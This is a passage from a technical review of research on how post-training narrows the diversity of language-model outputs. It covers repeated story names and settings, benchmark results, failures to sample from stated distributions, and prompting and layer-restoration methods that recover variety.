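Across stories, SFT removed 86% of the base model's variety. Across continuations of the same opening, it removed 17%, and DPO removed more than twice as much. Only the same-opening figures describe a response distribution, and they agree with the findings of Peeperkorn and colleagues.

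Even the first row looks different with human writing as the baseline, because DPO then accounts for most of the shortfall in variety. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers' did, which Li and colleagues describe as writing in too many directions at once. SFT brought the variation to slightly below the human level, and DPO cut it to half that level.

Another weakness of comparisons with a base model is that the base model usually continues raw text, while the later versions receive an instruction inside a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Li and colleagues say that their step from base to SFT changes both the training and the prompt format. The same is true of the comparison in *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which tests a new diversity measure on four OLMo 2 checkpoints. Peeperkorn and colleagues ran their instruction-tuned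 models with and without the template, and the template usually reduced variety further. Some of the loss attributed to SFT may therefore come from the prompt format. The steps from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR don't have this problem.

### Predictability along a response

Most of these scores treat a response as a whole. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) looks at the choices along the way, with a measure called the branching factor:

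branching factor = exp(entropy of the whole response / number of tokens)

A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. In the paper, alignment (its term for instruction and preference training) reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, the drop can be much larger, from 12 to 1.2.

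A low branching factor doesn't by itself mean that a model has one answer. A chatbot may begin almost every reply with the same few words of acknowledgment and vary what follows. Even with a branching factor of 1.2 at every token, fifty tokens allow the equivalent of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, equally likely responses, though these could all tell the same story.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, apart from any effect of alignment. This seems natural, because a story that has named its hero and setting has fewer ways to continue. But the entropy studies of GPT-2 and later base models found that uncertainty grew with length as errors accumulated, so the direction probably depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

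When text becomes more predictable as it gets longer, a difference in length can look like an effect of training. Suppose two models are equally uncertain at every position, with 2 nats of entropy per token for the first 50 tokens and 1 nat after that. One stops at 50 tokens and the other at 200. The first averages 2 nats per token, for a branching factor of 7.4, and the second averages 1.25 nats, for a branching factor of 3.5. The second model appears to have about half as many options per token only because it wrote more. This can affect real comparisons because, as Kirk and colleagues note, RLHF models tend to write longer responses. A fair comparison would use the same positions in both models' responses, or cut the responses to the same length. Li and colleagues repeated their style comparison with a fixed number of sentences, and the variety still collapsed.

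*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds that reasoning before the answer carries the concentration into later parts of a response. A reasoning model may have determined most of the content before it starts its final answer. That could help explain Think's narrow answers, although on most tasks they stayed narrow without the reasoning.

If alignment acts most strongly at the start of a response, where a study begins to measure also matters. Peeperkorn and colleagues began each of the 50 stories for a prompt with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, and Li and colleagues supplied at least 40% of each story. In both designs, the supplied text already settles much of the character and setting. Both studies found the largest loss of variety per prompt at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues let the model write its own opening and found that SFT removed most of the variety in stories. SFT may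 mainly narrow how a story begins, and DPO how it continues. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would only require running the same checkpoints with and without a supplied opening.

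## What the narrowing looks like in deployed models

In spring 2026, models from four developers wrote much the same story when asked for one without further detail. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of the request, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to each of GPT-5.4-Mini, Olmo 3 7B Think, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. About half of the 20,000 stories featured a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of eleven words, mostly names and occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker". Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Hamilton and Mimno chose small models so they could collect more samples, and say that larger models from the same families write similarly.

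The table shows how often four of the eleven words appear per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 7B Think | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

All four models share the lighthouse, but Gemini, GPT and Olmo each have a different favorite name.

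Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured how often two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name, using 20 models and four languages. The average was 7.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate was 18.8%, equivalent to choosing among about 5 equally common names, and GPT-5.4 Nano's was 3.8%, equivalent to about 26. Real-world popularity alone doesn't explain the models' favorites. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the civil registry, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

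The repetition also doesn't depend on particular names. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names lowered the average collision probability to about 1.6%, and most of the remaining collisions came from names that became frequent under the ban, such as Hemlock for Gemma 3 27B. In English, the share of characters with a name found in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

### Tracing the lighthouse to training data

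Only Olmo's developers have published their training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the pattern in that model alone. They worked in four steps:

1. A language model listed the names, settings and occupations in every generated story. Hamilton and Mimno kept words that at least half of the models used, and picked out the eleven most widespread.
2. They counted those words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.
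3. They trained a classifier to recognize fiction, ran it on Olmo 3's pretraining documents, and counted the words there.
4. They ran the same classifier on the post-training data. It found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the eleven words.

| Uses per million words | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
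| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The names most likely come from the post-training stories. Elara almost never appears in human fiction, and other language models wrote most of Olmo's post-training responses, so Olmo may have picked up such names from models that already used them often. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because it is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, but almost 200 times as common in Olmo's output as in those stories.

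Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate this work when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data cannot explain the pattern, and nobody has removed the 3,053 stories and retrained the model to see whether the lighthouse disappears. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models toward the safest stories in the data, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters.

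A simpler possible explanation is that Olmo is just imitating its training data. Maximum likelihood teaches a model what follows a particular kind of prompt, and much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, whose characters already have names. Suppose Elara appeared only in stories written for prompts that left the name open, and one story in sixty had such a prompt. Elara's rate in those stories would be 60 × 108, or about 6,500 per million words, so a model that imitated its data would use the name about as often as Olmo does. The same explanation would work for the lighthouse only if open prompts were much rarer, about one in 190. Hamilton and Mimno did not sort the training stories by how much their prompts specified, so we can't tell from their data whether this explanation is right.

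They also compared the training stages. At least one of the eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the stories in the reinforcement learning data. For DPO they counted only the preferred responses, so the increase may not mean that the later stages taught the pattern. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses just as often, the labels don't push the model toward them. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think's stories lost most of their variety at SFT. The intermediate versions of Olmo are public, so generating a few thousand stories from each would show when the name Elara starts to appear.

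### The same shape under different words

Stories can resemble each other in structure as well as in names and settings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that story openings and emotional arcs (the rise and fall of mood over a story) become uniform even in models trained with methods meant to preserve variety. Researchers usually judge such methods by differences in wording or in embeddings (the vectors that represent a text's meaning), neither of which is designed to detect a repeated plot shape. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data contain unintended signals in favor of certain patterns, which training then amplifies.

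A similar gap between surface and substance appears outside fiction. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares six models with human authors on writing mathematics problems and giving feedback on essays. About 49% of the human-written problems required only a calculation, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Corrections made up 25% of the human comments on essays and 56% of the models' comments. The models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than the human comments were. Masking surface details increased this difference to between 48% and 59%, which means more of the models' apparent variety was superficial.

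In both tasks, the forms people already used most became more common and the rare ones became rarer. Preference training with a small beta would have this effect if annotators slightly favored the usual form, but so would SFT on responses from a narrow source.

### Repetition within one model

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) measures how many different answers a user gets by repeating a request. It uses 100 prompts written to have many good answers and 1,000 more from real ChatGPT conversations. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Two responses count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs made that judgment and agreed with people on 79% of test pairs.

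They also scored usefulness out of 10. A reward model grades each response, repeats earn no points, and later responses count for less because users may stop asking. Under this formula, a model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
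| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest models gave the most varied answers, though the low usefulness of Llama 3.2 1B suggests that many of its answers were poor. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer Qwen3-4B scored 2.56 distinct answers when Samuel and colleagues ran the same test, so the problem also affects at least one newer model.

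Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single person would probably repeat an answer too. The human baseline measures variety across a group, and whether one model should match that variety depends on the request.

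Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to maximum likelihood training, which they say "inherently" pushes a model toward a single response per prompt, and to alignment methods that reward a single response. NoveltyBench doesn't test this explanation. In Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments, likelihood training restored the variety found in people's answers, which shows that the effect isn't inherent.

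In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found repetition on a larger scale. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models, then compared the responses' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. For 79% of the model-prompt pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues got an average of 0.805 when 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote metaphors on twelve topics.

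Schaeffer and colleagues dispute what a similarity above 0.8 means. Responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt score much higher even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared such answers, for example time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition of ideas remains after accounting for this overlap.

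Neither study had a human baseline. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied one by using prompts that already had answers from about three volunteers each. They chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages and sampled 50 responses to each from 23 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The average similarity between two responses was 0.857 when they came from the same model and 0.657 when they came from two people. The models' responses were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the scores, but cutting every response to 500 characters barely changed the gap under the two measures they rechecked.

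The gap was larger in languages that a model translated into well. A few very small models looked varied in Japanese and Basque only because their text was incoherent.

### Similarity between models

Comparing one model with several people confuses variation within an individual with variation between individuals, so it is fairer to compare different models with different people. Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.750 between models and 0.657 between people, which reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093. In Basque, people were more alike than models. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with shortened responses, so the greater length of the models' responses may account for some of the remaining gap.

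In *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar responses to each prompt came from about eight models on average. That is closer to the one model we would expect if each model had its own distinct answers than to the roughly 22 that Schaeffer and colleagues calculate for indistinguishable models.

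Short answers avoid the difficulties of embeddings because a program can check whether two words match. *The One-Word Census* asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, the most common answer made up at least 80% of the total. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same runner-up, which suggests that they rank possible answers in much the same order.

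The training mechanisms in the earlier sections can make a model repeat one answer, but different models could still converge on different answers, as Gemini did on Elias and GPT on Mara. Agreement between models also requires a shared starting preference.

When later training sharpens two models' preferences between answers, it exaggerates whatever agreement or disagreement they already had. Suppose two base models have both learned a 60/40 split between A and B from similar web text, so they give the same answer 52% of the time. If later training sharpens both splits to 95/5, they agree 90.5% of the time. But if one model had started at 40/60 and ended at 5/95, their agreement would fall from 48% to 9.5%.

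Jiang and colleagues suggest the shared preferences could come from common data sources or from text that other models wrote, but they tested neither explanation. A shared taste among annotators for familiar text could have the same effect.

### Facts

Models can also give a narrow range of information. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) put 200 prompts about each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They used another language model to break the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program to group claims that implied each other. They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims about each topic, using the entropy version of the measure. Because larger samples contain more of the rare claims, they trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of its source's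 full range of claims.

Variety rose over those three years in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, at 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. GPT-5's claims were therefore 15.7% less varied than the search results. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly says 18.7% less, which is how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5's claims.) The true gap may be larger, because the researchers could not fully correct for the many rare claims in the search results.

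GPT-5 is also far from typical. On average, models answering from memory scored about 940, less than a third of the search score. When they received relevant web pages with the prompt, the average rose to about 1,600. Within this range, smaller models again gave more varied answers than larger ones.

These results provide little information about the response distribution for a single prompt. The 1.7 million responses cover 27 models, two settings, 155 topics and 200 prompts, which is about one response per prompt, so the score mainly reflects variety across prompts. The rise since 2022 is therefore compatible with the repetition in *NoveltyBench*, and may only mean that newer models contain more information about each topic. The score also counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the variety in both the models' responses and the search results may be error.

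## Whether prompting or sampling settings bring the other answers back

A model can contain a lot of information about a topic and still give the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt. Training may have erased the other answers, or it may only have stopped the model from giving them. In the second case, users could get them back by changing the prompt or sampling settings, without retraining the model.

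### Describing a split and producing one

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100. The model answered 42 in 78% of calls and gave only 15 different numbers in total. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls.

When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B in all 200. The instruction changed which answer the model gave, but did not make its answers vary.

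Jang and colleagues measure the error with total variation distance, or how much probability would have to move:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_a − q_a|

Naming the bias in the prompt or showing GPT-4o 20 examples of the target distribution barely brought its answers closer to that distribution. Distance here is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so a model that always answers A is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 away from a 70/30 split in favor of A. Across five targets (that 70/30 split, a fair coin, an even choice among five options and two uneven five-way splits), GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52, close to the 0.54 that a model would score by always giving one of the most likely answers.

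Giving the model an algorithm for choosing at random did not bring the other answer back either. In one version, the model had to draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it fell below 0.7. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but its "random" numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. *String Seed of Thought*, a prompting method that *Forty Shades of Blue* lists among the alternatives to retraining, uses random strings to supply the missing randomness.

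GPT-4o did far better when a single call asked for 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves, with the average distance falling to 0.03 in both cases. The 20 answers were not independent draws, since they came in nearly the same order in every list, and for the coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. The model can balance each answer in a list against the earlier ones, but it has no access to answers from other calls. GPT-4o did poorly again when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one.

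These tests can't show that knowledge survived training, because the prompt stated the split and the model only had to repeat it. Jang and colleagues ran a more informative test with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. When a single call asked GPT-4o for the percentages in the population, the distance was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the single-call percentages were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

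In a smaller test, 57% of the combinations of person description and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Each description fits many people who disagree with one another, so the answers should have varied. Varying the option order and question wording between calls reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

So GPT-4o contained better information about public opinion than its sampled answers showed, although an error of 0.22 is still large. The claim in the paper's title is too broad for some newer models. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number, 73, in only 11% of calls and produced 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from 200 uniformly random draws. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time.

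### Adding fine-tuning in fractions

Jang and colleagues ran the same five targets on every published stage of OLMo 2 to find out when models lose the ability to sample. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09 and RLVR added 0.03, though these amounts might have been different if the stages had come in another order. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe only SFT, went from 0.20 to 0.45.

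They also scaled the effect of fine-tuning up and down. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights gives the change that fine-tuning made. Adding part of that change to the base model produces a partly tuned model, and adding more than the full change exaggerates the tuning. The table shows the average distance from the targets.

| Share of the weight change added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
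|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to Instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Every model in the table received the same prompt, so the trend can't come from the chat template. The template did make the problem worse, though, since Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 0.540 with its usual template. More training does not by itself cause the failure, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

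### Why temperature is not enough

Since the temperature T divides every logit, the ratio of A to B is

p_A / p_B = exp(gap / T)

where the gap is the difference between their logits. Without instructions, GPT-4o's gap was 6.5 nats. Telling the model to answer A 70% of the time widened the gap to 14.75.

With a gap of 14 nats, a 70/30 split requires a temperature T such that exp(14/T) = 0.7/0.3, so T = 14/0.847 ≈ 16.5. The measured gap would require T = 17.4. OpenAI allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would still appear only once in about 1,100 draws with a 14-nat gap.

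A higher temperature limit wouldn't help, because temperature also raises the probability of every other token. Suppose the vocabulary contains another 128,000 tokens, each 30 nats below A in log probability. At a temperature of 1, the model draws one of these tokens about once in 80 million draws. At 16.5, A and B have a 70/30 ratio, but the model draws one of them only about once in 15,000 draws, and the other draws are all junk tokens.

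The same thing happens at more ordinary temperatures. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models name a random US state or write random digits, tasks for which they could calculate the probability of every valid answer. As they raised the temperature, invalid answers gained a lot of probability before the valid ones evened out. This trade-off got worse as responses got longer. For an idealized model, they prove that if almost all responses must be valid, each position where more than one token is valid at least halves the share of valid responses the model effectively uses, so ten such positions leave at most about a thousandth of them.

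Sampling filters usually keep out junk by discarding low-ranked tokens, which works only if good tokens rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on a story that began with "In" by forcing Qwen3.5-35B to continue with tokens from far down its ranking and then letting it finish. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", while those ranked 10,002nd ("Eco-Station") and 35,007th ("Darth") led to stories that a judge model scored 10 out of 10. Any rank cutoff that removed the 208th token would also remove the other two.

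This also shows that the model could write decent stories from openings it would almost never choose. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues limited the first two steps to tokens that the judge considered valid, semantic diversity was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard filter and 0.25 without a filter. But a new opening doesn't remove every habit. Two of the 11 stories they published from the "In" test still feature someone named Elara.

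Raising the temperature has helped only a little in other tests too. On 13 of the survey questions, raising it from 1 to 1.5 changed the figure for GPT-4o's pooled answers from 0.479 to 0.463. Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that collapse persisted at high temperatures and that chat template markers restricted what models wrote.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to annotators' preference for familiar text, propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling:

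1. The prompt asks for several responses, usually five, and a probability for each. It can also ask for unusual ones, for instance with probabilities below 0.10.
2. The model writes all the responses and their probabilities in one reply.
3. The user keeps the whole set, or software picks one response, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. To get more responses, the software repeats the request. Thirty responses take six calls.

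A model that always gives its most likely reply will answer "Tell me a joke about coffee" with the same joke every time. If the prompt instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a list of five, so the same model has to produce several jokes.

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of a direct request on poems, stories and jokes. Zhang and colleagues also tracked diversity on a poetry task through Tulu 3 70B's training stages. The base model scored 45.4%. The score under a direct request fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the DPO model's score to about 30%, recovering a little over half of the drop. The weights were the same under both prompts, so the DPO model must still have contained that variety.

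The test with US states is stronger evidence of retained knowledge, because the prompt gave no target. When asked directly for a state, models kept naming California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from how often each state appears in a large public pretraining dataset.

It is less clear that the probabilities are necessary. People rated how different pairs of responses were on a scale from 1 to 4:

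| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five responses | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five responses. For poems and stories, most of it came from also asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the correct ones with a plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

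Quality falls if the prompt asks for too many responses. The drop is larger in smaller models, which also gain less variety. When a user wants only one story, asking for five also takes more compute, because the model has to write all of them.

### Asking for a particular point of view

Users who know which perspective they want can ask for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models can still comply with such requests after training on only one side of a disagreement. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, using multiple-choice questions. They used SFT with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO and RLHF.

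Early in the first pass through the data, the SFT models began choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions. At that point many could still take the other side when prompted to, but this ability declined with further training. With DPO and RLHF, it declined more when the KL penalty was weaker. The final Llama models could almost never take the other side.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether models that didn't take the other side were able to. They described a perspective to the model and asked which of the two answers expressed it. On most questions where a model failed to follow instructions, it also failed this recognition test, which suggests that it had lost the knowledge it needed to follow them.

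But when Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the final Llama models on the recognition questions alone, a small number of updates raised scores on both recognition and following instructions from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The models' defaults mostly stayed the same. So few updates are unlikely to have taught a model what collectivism is. The one-sided training more likely taught it to pick the same kind of answer whatever the question asked. Some models that failed the multiple-choice test could still argue for the other side in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too.

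The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from transfer between two nearly identical tasks. Dierking and colleagues also say that their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, which train on many objectives. The setup still shows that a model's default answer is a poor guide to what it can do, since its default answers and its abilities changed at very different speeds.

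### Putting back part of the base model

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced some of a tuned model's layers with the corresponding layers from its base model. They tried replacing every run of consecutive layers and tested each result on a simple task, such as giving a random digit from 0 to 5. They chose the run whose replacement gave the most even spread over valid answers, provided the probability of a valid answer stayed at 90% or more of the tuned model's level. This selected 6 layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, 16 layers of Qwen2.5 7B and 11 of Gemma 2 9B.

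They then asked 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a national park in the United States", and collected 128 answers to each. The table gives the share of all correct answers that appeared at least once.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 20% | 9% | 10% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 33% | 12% | 17% |
| Verbalized sampling, four answers per call | 37% | 25% | 19% |
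| Restored layers | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| Restored layers, temperature of 1.5 | 62% | 41% | 51% |
| Restored layers, verbalized sampling | 64% | 32% | 36% |

At least about 92% of the answers were correct in every case. Temperature helped here, probably because the gaps between answers were smaller than in the 70/30 test and a filter removed unlikely tokens. But it helped less than either of the other methods and worked better after the layers had changed. The choice of layers also mattered. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack had almost no effect, while restoring the last layers of Qwen reduced the share of correct answers to 70%.

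In creative writing, restoring layers raised semantic diversity by an average of 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%. The published scores for Qwen's poems and stories are identical, which looks like a copying error, but they account for only two of the nine results in that average. On mathematics problems that the tuned Gemma got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, restoring layers raised the share solved within 64 attempts from 26% to 84%. Almost any change looks good on problems chosen because the tuned model failed them, and just averaging the base and tuned weights raised the share to 44%. Zhang, Wang and Soh tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

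### Erased or out of reach

Restoring the base model's layers shows that the damage is reversible, but not that the tuned model still contained the missing answers, since the restored layers could have supplied them. Recognition tuning also changes the weights, so it has the same problem to a lesser degree. Only methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as a new prompt or a forced opening, can show what a tuned model has kept.

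By that standard, the evidence is strongest for short answers. Tuned models could list the states and estimate survey results much better than they could sample from either. For these tasks, training mostly damaged how models choose an answer and left their knowledge intact.

Stories and poems fall in between. A different prompt recovered about half of the variety that Tulu 3 had lost. The rest may be gone, may need a better prompt, or may have been poor writing that isn't worth recovering. Changing the prompt also doesn't always work. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Olmo 3 Think's reasoning, its answers stayed narrow on most tasks.

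For reasoning problems, the evidence is mixed. Zhou and Li found that a model could complete many number puzzles once they supplied an opening it no longer used, so it had kept those solutions. But none of the temperatures Dang and colleagues tried restored the pass@k their models had lost during SFT, and the theorem prover that Kruszewski and colleagues trained without a KL penalty stopped solving some problems altogether. Nobody supplied openings for those proofs, so the prover may still have been able to finish some of them.
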